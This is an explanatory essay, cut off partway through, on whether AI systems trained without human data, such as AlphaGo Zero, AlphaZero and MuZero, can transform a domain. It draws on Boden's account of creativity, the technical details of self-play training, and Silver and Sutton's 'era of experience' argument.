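# Learning without human data: does it free an AI system to transform a domain?

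## Rules, training data and kinds of creativity

In 2015 the AI company DeepMind developed AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Its training began with records of games between strong human players. DeepMind then built a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned entirely by playing against itself. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), it used no human data and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. The philosopher Marta Halina reports in *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021) that AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

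That score supports two different conclusions. The human games may have held AlphaGo back, and a system trained without them may be able to reach ideas that no person would have had. Or AlphaGo Zero may only have searched more thoroughly, since every move it made was legal under rules that people wrote, and it aimed at a win that people had defined. For the language models and other learners that researchers now train in related ways, it is also unclear whether removing human data lets a system change a domain or only search more widely within the limits set by the rules and the goal.

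### Rules and habits in Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point, which is an intersection on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, and they leave the board only when captured. A player captures an opponent's stone, or a connected group of stones, by filling the last empty point next to it. Players use their stones to surround empty points, which become their territory. The game ends when both players pass, and the higher score wins. Under the Chinese rules that AlphaGo used, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of points in their territory, and White receives 7.5 extra points for moving second.

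The rules of Go are short, but a player typically has about 250 moves to choose from. Halina gives the number of legal positions as 10¹⁷⁰, compared with 10⁸⁰ atoms in the known universe. No human or machine can check them all, so any player needs a way to decide which moves to consider. Over some three thousand years, people have built up a large stock of advice on this. It includes joseki, which are standard sequences of corner moves that players regard as fair to both sides, and proverbs, such as the warning that the second line from the edge is the route to defeat.

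Constitutive rules help to define a game. In Go, they include the rules for capturing and winning and the ban on placing two stones in one turn, so a player who places two is no longer playing Go. Strategic conventions are shared beliefs or habits about how to play well, such as the proverb against crawling along the second line. A player who ignores the proverb may well lose but is still playing Go. Changing a constitutive rule produces a different game. For example, Tibetan Go, a variant that Halina mentions, awards extra points to a player who occupies all four corner points of the board.

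### Learning from records and learning from results

Game-playing programs of this kind contain a policy, which gives each possible action a probability. For example, in some position the policy might give move A a probability of 0.6, move B 0.3 and move C 0.1. Training changes these probabilities, and it matters here where the reason for each change comes from.

Supervised learning uses examples paired with the right answer. In Go, each example is a position from a recorded game, and the answer is the move the expert played there. Training slightly raises the probability that the policy assigns to that move and lowers the probabilities of the others. After millions of positions, the policy predicts expert moves fairly well.

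In reinforcement learning, the program acts without being given the answers and then receives a reward, a number that training is designed to increase. In Go, the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the program tried C and went on to win, training raises the probability of C; if it lost, training lowers it. A single result is poor evidence about a single move, since players often win despite a blunder, so the method depends on a very large number of games.

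In their simplest forms, supervised learning and reinforcement learning are almost the same calculation. Supervised learning adjusts the program in the direction that increases log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's move a in situation s. Basic reinforcement learning makes the same adjustment for the program's own move, multiplied by the reward. Supervised learning therefore cannot raise the probability of a move that no expert ever plays, however good it is, but reinforcement learning can if the program tries the move.

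The program also needs an opponent. In self-play it plays copies of itself, so it produces its own examples, and its opponent improves as it does.

Expert records and self-play produce different training distributions, meaning the range of examples a system learns from and how often each occurs. If experts avoid an opening, the positions that follow from it hardly appear in their records. *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models* (2026) uses the word "zeitgeist" for the patterns that dominate a system's training environment, and holds that they define what is typical or expected in a domain. A policy that imitates expert games learns what is typical of those games, including any mistakes. In self-play, the policy generates its own distribution, which shifts whenever the policy changes. That distribution can still be incomplete, because a policy that almost never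 tries a move gathers almost no evidence about it. Moves can therefore be neglected even without human prejudice.

### What people still supply

"Without human data" is a narrower phrase than it sounds. People can give a learning system records of behaviour (such as games, texts or worked solutions), rules or, more generally, an environment to act in, and a reward. AlphaGo Zero did without only the records. Its designers supplied the rules, which the program used to simulate possible continuations, and a reward that depended on who won. They also designed the program, including a neural network whose structure, as Halina points out, matches the grid of the board. The title of the 2017 paper, which includes the phrase "without human knowledge", is broader than the abstract, where the researchers make an exception for the rules.

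The rules of Go settle who has won, so it is easy to overlook the reward, but other domains lack such a ready-made measure of success. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2009) describes a graphics program that Karl Sims wrote in 1991. It makes random changes to its own image-generating rules and shows twelve pictures at a time, and a person picks one or two as parents of the next generation. Sims gave it no automatic score because he did not know which visual qualities to favour. Boden compares it with an early program that evolved an efficient method of sorting numbers, a task where anyone can state exactly what success means. Neither program learned by imitating human work, but Sims's program needs a human judgement at every generation, while the sorting program needs only a test that somebody writes once. It is therefore much easier to do without human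 records where people can specify precisely in advance what they want.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Much of the dispute about self-taught programs uses terms that Boden developed well before AlphaGo. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, counts an idea or artefact as creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. New can mean new to whoever has the id, or new in human history. A program that worked out a textbook joseki for itself would produce something new in the first sense but not the second. Boden asks what sort of process could produce ideas that at least appear creative, and leaves aside whether a computer could "really" be creative, which she regards as a philosophical question.

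She distinguishes three such processes:

- **Combinational creativity** puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Boden's example is Macbeth's description of sleep as someone knitting up a torn sleeve. The combination works because sleep mends a worried mind much as knitting mends cloth.
- **Exploratory creativity** finds new and valuable ideas within an existing conceptual space, which for the moment can mean a style or a theory. Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, cites Dickens, who placed seven adjectives in front of a noun to describe Scrooge. English grammar had always permitted this, though many readers had probably never noticed.
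- **Transformational creativity** alters or drops one of the defining dimensions of the space, so that ideas become possible that were not possible before. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, and in doing so opened up the whole field of aromatic chemistry.

Boden concedes that the border between exploring and transforming is not sharp. Any rule change, however trivial, allows something the old rules excluded. She prefers to count superficial tweaks as exploration and to judge in each case how fundamental the change is.

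Boden could still apply the distinction strictly. The BACON programs, from Pat Langley and Herbert Simon's group at Carnegie Mellon University, recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from the kind of experimental data that early scientists had used. She classed these programs as exploratory, whatever the quality of their findings, because people had already chosen the question. Their programmers had set them to look for mathematical relationships, trying the simplest first, whereas Galileo and his successors had needed to ask whether mathematics described such events at all.

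*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) is similarly strict about agents built on language models. People choose these agents' tools in advance, and the tools fit the existing conception of the domain, which suggests that the agents cannot come close to transforming it. The paper also calls testing for transformational creativity an open and possibly unsolvable problem. Boden, however, thought that a program that can rewrite its own rules, as Sims's does, might sometimes transform its space, though she doubted that Sims's program could keep a new style once it had produced one.

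### Two readings of "conceptual space"

All of this depends on what a conceptual space is, and Boden's answer varies. In the 2004 essay it is a "disciplined way of thinking that's familiar to (and valued by) a certain social group". People pick it up from their culture, and examples include styles of painting, theories in chemistry and fashions in cooking. But her examples in the next paragraph are noughts-and-crosses, where people have long since made every possible move, and chess, where the number of possible moves is astronomically large. Here the space seems to contain whatever the rules permit, even if no social group has ever thought of it. The 1994 text is closer to this second sense. There the space is the generative system that underlies a domain and fixes its range of possibilities, and chess moves are again an example.

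In *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds*, a review of the second edition of Boden's book, Terry Dartnall (2005) complained that the notion of a conceptual space was hard to pin down. He settled on reading it in terms of rules, then objected that a system of rules builds things out of separate elements, while a potter shaping clay does not assemble anything from parts. This objection does not apply to Go, since a game of Go is a sequence of separate placements, but another of Dartnall's points does. *Hamlet* belongs to the space of structures that English grammar allows, but knowing this does not help us understand what is creative about it. Similarly, every legal game of Go, whether a beginner's or a champion's, belongs to the space that the rules define. If that is the space, no human master has ever transformed Go by playing it, and no program could.

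Boden seems to have been comfortable with this for games. In a comment on her essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), the computer scientist Alan Bundy proposed treating the rules of rugby as a conceptual space, which a team explores by inventing a new tactic and the International Rugby Board transforms by amending the rules. Boden called it a nice example. Bundy also argued, and Boden partly agreed, that when a program changes its rules, a programmer has usually decided beforehand which changes it can make, and so has done the hard part.

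If the conceptual space is instead a community's way of thinking, it includes joseki and proverbs as well as the rules, and a player whose games persuade professionals to give up those joseki and proverbs has changed the space without changing any rules. The choice of definition alone can decide whether AlphaGo counts as transformative, even when there is no dispute about what happened on the board. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) takes the space to be a domain's rules and constraints, so it classes AlphaGo's move 37, a celebrated surprise from the match with Lee Sedol, as exploratory. Halina starts from the definition that mentions a social group and concludes that AlphaGo radically transformed the conceptual space of Go.

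Recent work on AI tends to describe the space in terms of rules. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026), for instance, describes it as a set of rules and constraints. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) uses looser wording, describing transformation as a change to a domain's "enabling constraints". These include foundational assumptions as well as rules, so a belief that every expert shares might count as one.

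*Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a framework for reasoning in language models, makes the division explicit. It separates the requirements of a task that must stay fixed, H, from the rules or assumptions that may change, R. In an ordinary search for a solution s to a problem P, both stay as they are, and the model samples from

p(s | P, H, R).

In a transformational search the model first samples a new set of assumptions, R′, and then looks for a solution under them:

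p(R′ | P, H, R), followed by p(s | P, H, R′).

For Go, the legal moves and the winning condition naturally belong in H, and the joseki and proverbs in R. Overturning a convention would then count as a transformation even though the game stays the same.

AlphaGo Zero still fits the scheme awkwardly. In Boden's deepest cases, someone thinks something that the conceptual spaces in their own mind had previously made impossible. AlphaGo Zero never held the human conventions, so it had no human R to replace, unless one counts the habits it picked up and dropped during training. On the community reading, the people whose way of thinking changed were the players who studied its games.

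## How AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

AlphaGo Zero reused most of the original AlphaGo's components, but it learned only from self-play, whereas the original had also learned from human games.

### AlphaGo: imitation, then self-play

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy to imitate people, using 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, a website where people play Go. The policy was a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. On games held back from training, it picked the human player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. The team also trained a much cruder policy that matched the human move only 24.2% of the time but took two microseconds to choose a move instead of three milliseconds.

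Next, a copy of the imitation policy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training adjusted it according to who won. The refined policy beat the imitation policy in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, even though Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the policy did not look ahead.

The team also trained a value network for AlphaGo, which takes a position and predicts who will win. When trained on complete human games from KGS, the network memorised their results, so its average squared error was 0.19 on games from its training set but 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the refined policy play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on a single position from each. This brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. So even in AlphaGo, the value network learned from self-play,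 although the policy that played those games had first been trained to imitate human play.

AlphaGo combined these components in a tree search, which looks ahead by simulating possible continuations and comparing their results. In each simulation, AlphaGo followed promising moves until it reached a position it had not yet examined. It scored that position by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a rollout, a quick game that the crude policy played to the end. After many simulations, it played the move it had tried most often.

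The imitation policy was better at suggesting moves for the search than the stronger policy refined by self-play. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a diverse set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The program that played in public therefore considered moves roughly in proportion to how likely a person was to play them, and relied largely on self-play to decide between them.

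### Move 37

In the second game of the match in Seoul, AlphaGo, playing Black, placed move 37 on the fifth line from the edge. Halina explains that players conventionally use the third line to take territory and the fourth to gain influence. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) recalls that commentators agreed almost unanimously that no human would have played the move. Lee Sedol took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

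Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, traces this figure to the imitation policy. It is an estimate of how often people like those on the KGS server would choose the move, not of how good the move was. DeepMind's researchers later described the server's games as amateur, so the figure is at best a rough guide to what a top professional might do.

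The same policy also guided AlphaGo's search, so the search began with move 37 almost ruled out, but AlphaGo chose it anyway. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value during self-play. The design largely supports this, since the value network learned from self-play games. But each evaluation also included rollouts by a policy that imitated people, and the search compared continuations during the game, so AlphaGo need not have learned everything beforehand. Bailey also points out that a second AlphaGo, trained on the same human games, might never have explored such moves in self-play and so might not have found move 37.

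Move 37, often the first example people give of a machine going beyond human habits, came from a system that started with human data. It is therefore not evidence that a program must learn without human records to surprise experts. A probability of 1 in 10,000 doesn't put a move out of human reach either, since Google gave the same figure for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.

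### One network and a search

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights in a single network, which replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position, including the last few board positions and whose turn it is, and θ is the network's weights. The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The output v is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player about to move. The network's input was just the stones, whereas earlier versions also received hand-designed features (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). The new program also used no rollouts and relied on v alone to judge positions.

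Instead of relying only on the result of a whole game, AlphaGo Zero got a separate correction for each move from its own search. Before every move in training it ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. For each move a in each position s that the simulations reached, it kept three numbers:

- N(s, a), how many times the simulations had tried the move;
- Q(s, a), the average value of the positions that followed from it;
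- P(s, a), the probability that the network originally gave it.

Each simulation starts from the current position and keeps following the move with the highest score until it arrives somewhere new. The network evaluates the new position, and the program then adds 1 to N and updates Q for every move along the path. The score is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where Σ N is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position. The first part favours moves that have led to good positions so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as N grows. The constant c controls how much the bonus matters.

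When the search ends, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, each move's probability is its share of the visits, which keeps the games varied. After that, the program plays the most visited move. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, π usually gives much stronger moves than p does. The search corrects the network's first guess by looking ahead, which gives the program a better policy than its current one to learn from.

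### How the search reaches an unlikely move

Search alone would not cure a policy's neglect of rare moves, since it spends most of its visits on moves that the network already favours. DeepMind's remedy was to add random noise to the probabilities at the root of the search, which is the position actually on the board:

P(s, a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

The values of η are random and add up to 1 across all legal moves. The researchers drew them from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which gives most moves almost nothing and a few moves a sizeable share.

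Suppose that c = 1 and the search has made 900 visits, so √(Σ N) = 30. The favourite move has had 600 of those visits, and a rare move has had none. The noise happens to give the favourite 0 and the rare move 0.08.

| | Favourite | Rare move |
|---|---|---|
| Visits N | 600 | 0 |
| Average value Q | 0.52 | 0 |
| P without noise | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Score without noise | 0.52 + 0.5 × 30/601 ≈ 0.545 | 0.0001 × 30/1 = 0.003 |
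| P with noise | 0.375 | about 0.0201 |
| Score with noise | 0.52 + 0.375 × 30/601 ≈ 0.539 | 0.0201 × 30/1 ≈ 0.602 |

Without noise, the search would never try the rare move. The move's bonus grows with the total number of visits, but it would take around 27 million visits for its score to match that of a favourite whose value stayed at 0.52, and AlphaGo Zero's training searches stopped at 1,600. Adding noise raises the rare move's score above the favourite's, so the next simulation tries it.

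If the network gives the new position a value of −0.1, the rare move's score drops to about 0.20 and the search returns to the favourite. If the value is 0.6, the score rises to about 0.90 and the search explores that move further. The move may then collect enough visits to take a substantial share of π, and training will raise its probability for future games.

The noise gives rare moves a chance but doesn't guarantee that the program will find the good ones. In a position with 250 legal moves, a given move receives a share of the noise of 0.08 or more in fewer than 2% of searches. That is enough for an opening position that recurs often, but a middle-game position may never recur. The network may also misjudge an unfamiliar position and reject a good move after a single evaluation. Such gaps may help explain why odd play could defeat a strong program trained in the same way, as *Adversarial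 Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports.

The original AlphaGo could also reach unlikely moves by searching far more. The version that played Lee searched 100,000 moves per second, according to Okun's report on a 2017 talk by DeepMind's David Silver. Over a minute or two, the bonus for a move like move 37 had time to grow.

### Learning from the search and the result

When a training game ends, the program stores each position with the search's probabilities π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs were from these targets:

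l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the predicted one. If the network predicted v = 0.2 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44.

The middle term compares the network's probabilities with the search's. Suppose the network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search made 20%, 10% and 70% of its visits to them. The term would be about 1.83. If the network matched the search exactly, the term would be about 0.80, its minimum for those visits. Training lowers the term by shifting probability from A and B to C.

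The last term penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising particular games. DeepMind set its constant c, which is separate from the c in the search score, to 0.0001.

If π were a human expert's move, the middle term would be ordinary supervised learning. AlphaGo Zero instead trains its network to imitate its own search. A better network improves the search, so the target keeps improving too. In principle, the network and the search could have reinforced each other's mistakes, but training stays tied to Go through z, the game's result under the rules.

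After every 1,000 training steps, DeepMind also tested the new network in 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced the best one only if the new network won more than 55% of them. The best network then generated the next 25,000 games. Three hours into training, the program concentrated on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. By 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several fights at once. It discovered many standard corner sequences (joseki) on its own and later preferred variations that professionals had not known.

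### The match results

In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the same time limits as the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

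For a second run, DeepMind doubled the number of main blocks in the network and trained it for 40 days on 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero then played AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, and won 89 games to 11.

The researchers also ran a tournament with five seconds per move and rated each program's strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

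| Program | First learned from | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | Self-play | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (the 2015 version) | Human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Self-play | 3,055 |

With a lead of 327 points over Master, AlphaGo Zero should win about 87% of their games, which fits the match score. Much of AlphaGo Zero's playing strength came from looking ahead during the game. Without this search, the network's rating (bottom row) was more than 2,100 points lower, slightly below that of the program that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

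### Did removing the human games make the difference?

None of DeepMind's comparisons is a clean experiment, which would train two copies of the same program with the same network, search, inputs and computing time. One copy would start from human games and the other from random weights, and both would then learn by self-play.

The 100–0 result is the least informative of them, because AlphaGo Zero also had a much better network than AlphaGo Lee. To measure that advantage, DeepMind trained four network designs on one fixed set of self-play games. Switching to a newer design, the residual network, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero led AlphaGo Lee by 1,446 points. The gains and the lead were measured in separate tournaments, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the network design clearly accounts for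 a large part of the gap.

For a fairer comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on the KGS games. This human-trained network was better at predicting human moves, choosing the professional's move in 54.3% of positions against 49.0% for the three-day AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was the better player within 24 hours of training. DeepMind's researchers took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the published learning curves show the human-trained player levelling off at about 3,500 Elo, some 500 points below AlphaGo Zero.

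That may be right, but the human-trained network never went on to learn by self-play. It copied a fixed set of moves, while AlphaGo Zero learned from a search that kept improving. The result shows that self-play beats imitation alone, but not whether starting with human games would have helped or harmed a program that then learned by self-play.

DeepMind's text and the accompanying table also conflict on which network better predicted the winners of professional games. The text says the human-trained network did, but the table shows a larger error for that network (0.207) than for AlphaGo Zero (0.177). *Neural Networks for Chess* also interprets the curves as favouring AlphaGo Zero after about 15 hours. If the table is correct, AlphaGo Zero predicted the winners of professional games more accurately than the human-trained network, even though it was worse at predicting the players' moves.

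Human games can also take a program further than the comparison might suggest. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes CrazyAra, which plays a form of chess where players can put captured pieces back on the board. CrazyAra learned from about 570,000 human games, without self-play, and used tree search when playing. It beat the 2017 world champion, Justin Tan, 4–1, although Tan was rated more than 400 points above the average player in its training data. Five games is a small sample, but the result indicates that a program that imitates people and then looks ahead can play much better than the typical person it learned from.

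Copying can also work well when the player being copied is strong. *Chessformer* (2026) reports on chess networks that learned by imitating a fixed collection of games from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that taught itself from a random start. Two kinds of network had produced such games, and the imitators became almost equally strong whichever kind they copied. The researchers concluded that the strength of the player being copied mattered far more than the type of network behind it. If so, the main problem with the KGS games was that they were not good enough.

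AlphaGo Master comes closest to the missing experiment. It used the same type of network, learning algorithm and kind of search as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human data. Some of the human influence may have been indirect, because Okun reports that Master's networks learned from its predecessors' self-play games. Master also kept the handcrafted features and the rollouts. Rollouts had helped the original AlphaGo, which combined them with a value network and won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of the two. But the same crude rollouts could have handicapped Master, whose network was much better. AlphaGo Zero also needed about three weeks of its 40-day run to reach Master's level. These results don't show how much of Zero's 327-point lead came from leaving out the human games.

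### What the replications add

Other groups soon rebuilt the system. Facebook's version, ELF OpenGo, trained for two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), and then won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. The Chinese company Tencent built PhoenixGo, which *Learning to Play* (2026) lists among the programs based on AlphaGo Zero's design. Leela Zero relied on volunteers who donated computing time. Together, these projects leave no serious doubt that a program can reach superhuman strength at Go without human games.

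They are less useful for comparing a start from human games with a random start, because they mostly set one self-taught program against another. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), for example, the self-play program KataGo won 246 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo after using far less computation. KataGo learned without human game records, but its efficiency came partly from some human knowledge of Go that engineers had built in. They gave it handcrafted features and had it predict extra facts about each game, such as which player would end up owning each point.

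Leela Zero is also a complicated case because it trained at various points on games from ELF OpenGo, a stronger program, which probably sped up its progress. So a self-taught program can benefit from a stronger player's games. These matches do not settle whether weaker human games help or hinder.

### What DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's researchers listed the knowledge of Go that someone would have to replace to apply their program to another game:

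- **The rules.** The program knew which moves were legal, what position each would produce and when a game was over.
- **A scoring method.** Training used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a definite result even when the players stop before settling the borders of their territory. The official matches used Chinese rules.
- **The shape of the board.** The network received each position as a 19 by 19 image.
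- **Symmetries.** Rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change who is winning, so each position could yield up to eight training examples. The program also treated Black and White alike, apart from White's compensation for moving second.

Earlier Go programs had a standard rule against filling in their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, because doing so is nearly always a terrible move. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this rule and had to learn to avoid such moves.

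People also made choices about parts of the system that aren't specific to Go. The network's design came from work on image recognition, and the team used an automatic procedure to tune the search settings for strong self-play. These choices gave the program no knowledge of how to play well, but they affected what it could learn in a few days.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

In December 2017, DeepMind applied almost the same method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, from random play and the rules. Within 24 hours it had reached superhuman strength in all three and beaten a world-champion program in each. As *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, AlphaZero used its latest network to generate the next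 games, and no longer required a new network to win a match before taking over. It also could not use AlphaGo Zero's built-in assumption that rotating the board leaves a position equivalent, because pawns in chess move in only one direction.

Chess was a better test than Go in one respect. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) points out that after AlphaGo, a Go program could be measured only against people who could no longer compete, whereas conventional chess programs were already far stronger than any human. But a program can beat every available opponent without playing perfectly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that programs like AlphaZero can become champions without becoming true experts, particularly in games where the right move depends on a pattern across the whole position that self-play rarely reveals.

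AlphaZero still needed the rules to look ahead, because it used them to work out what the board would look like after each simulated move. MuZero, which followed in 2020, learned a substitute for the rules. It converted the current position into a list of numbers and learned to predict how those numbers would change after each move. It used the numbers to predict the reward, the eventual result and the best next moves. Training compared these predictions with what happened in real games and with the results of the search. The numbers did not have to represent a board that a person could recognise, as long as the predictions were good. Because MuZero did not have to be given the rules for its search, DeepMind could also use it for Atari video games, where nobody had written out the rules in a form that a search could use.

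Communications of the ACM, introducing an interview with Silver, describes the later programs as learning "without even knowing the rules". This is true of the search, but a separate program enforced the rules in MuZero's games. It kept track of the real board, supplied the legal moves for the current position, and determined the winner. MuZero could therefore never play an illegal move, although its search could include them when looking ahead.

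## The view that human data is a ceiling

The best-known case for learning without human data comes from David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who later won the Turing Award. They argue that a system that only imitates people cannot get far beyond what people know, but one that learns from its own experience can keep improving.

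### From a passing remark to a general claim

Silver and the other researchers mention the idea only briefly, near the start of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). They write that expert data is often expensive or unreliable, and that even reliable data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner". Their evidence was that AlphaGo Zero overtook a network that only imitated human games. In a commentary on the work, the computer scientist Satinder Singh took the results to suggest more broadly that systems based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human ..." (quoted in Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017).

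Silver went further in an interview for MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019). He said that AlphaZero has to work out everything for itself, so "every single step is a creative leap", and that its insights are creative because humans did not supply them. This standard depends on where an idea comes from, so AlphaZero is creative even when it rediscovers a joseki that every professional knows. A program could therefore meet the standard without changing anything about Go or chess. Boden requires surprise and value as well as novelty, and it is doubtful that every small improvement in training qualifies.

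In Silver's more telling example, from chess, AlphaZero was playing Stockfish, then the top conventional chess program, and gave up four pawns in a row before trying to give up a fifth. Stockfish calculated that it was winning easily, while AlphaZero rated its own position as better. Silver blamed the part of Stockfish that scores positions, which at the time reflected human ideas of what a good position looks like. Stockfish could look many moves ahead, but unless it reached the end of the game, it still had to judge the last position it reached by those ideas, so more searching could not correct a mistake in them.

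Silver also admitted that these results came from specialised domains and took a massive amount of computing power. He pointed out that if someone changes the rules of a game, a person does not need another 2,000 years to work out how to play.

### Sutton's history of AI

Less than three weeks after that interview, Sutton (2019) made a historical argument for the view in *The Bitter Lesson*. He saw a recurring pattern across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a domain into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge starts to hinder further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from general methods that improve with more computation. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

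Sutton's explanation is mostly that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it will overtake one that depends on its designers' insight, often not long after a typical research project ends. He argues that human knowledge and computation don't have to conflict but do in practice, because time spent on one is taken from the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and programs full of human knowledge are harder to scale up.

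The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In the 1970s, statistical methods for speech recognition beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges, but later replaced them with neural networks that make far fewer assumptions about images.

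These cases are about knowledge that researchers write into a program, which is different from human data. Modern speech recognition, one of Sutton's successes, learns from huge training sets of human speech. A large language model also fits his approach quite well, combining a general learning method with enormous computation, yet it learns from more human writing than any earlier system. So the history is a good argument against hand-built expertise, but it doesn't show that human data limits a learner. Sutton comes closer to that view at the end of the essay, where he asks for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

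A DeepMind team that included Silver, Singh and Junhyuk Oh later took Sutton's advice further. AlphaGo Zero's designers had written its learning rule, the formula that turns results into changes in the network's weights. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, the team reported using a machine to discover such a rule. A second neural network determined how a population of learning agents adjusted their policies and predictions. The team repeatedly adjusted this second network, across many environments, in the direction that helped the agents collect more reward. The resulting rule outperformed the existing hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games, and it outperformed several leading ones on tests that had played no part in its discovery. People still chose the environments and rewards, and wrote the method for improving the rule.

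### The argument for an "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turned these ideas into an argument about AI in general. It has three main premises:

1. **Valuable human data is running out.** In mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the sources that could improve a strong system, or soon will.
2. **Imitation cannot pass what people know.** Existing records do not contain the theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs that nobody has yet discovered.
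3. **Experience grows with the learner.** As an agent gets stronger, its interactions with its environment produce more useful data. A fixed procedure for generating examples would soon have nothing left to teach it.

Silver and Sutton conclude that experience will become the main source of improvement and will eventually dwarf the human data that systems use today.

One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. This is good evidence that experience can take a system well beyond its initial data, but it doesn't show that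 AlphaProof would have done better without the human proofs it started with.

Nobody can copy a proof that does not exist yet, but recombining existing work can still produce something new. *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Silver's view of language models as the claim that they only ever recombine what humans have already written. Yet a theorem may follow from two published results that nobody has thought to put together, which would be combinational creativity in Boden's terms. Human data is therefore a firm limit for a system that copies single examples, but much less so for one that combines them.

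Experience also accumulates faster in some domains than in others. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games within days because a computer can simulate Go almost instantly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug still needs real-world trials, which take time, and suggest that such delays might usefully slow AI self-improvement. The same delays would limit how much an agent could learn from experience in medicine.

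### What the agents would do differently

Silver and Sutton write that self-play worked on closed problems with precisely defined rewards but never extended to open-ended problems in the real world. Language models then offered breadth but lost "an agent's ability to self-discover its own knowledge". They propose four changes to get both, rather than simply giving AlphaZero more computing power.

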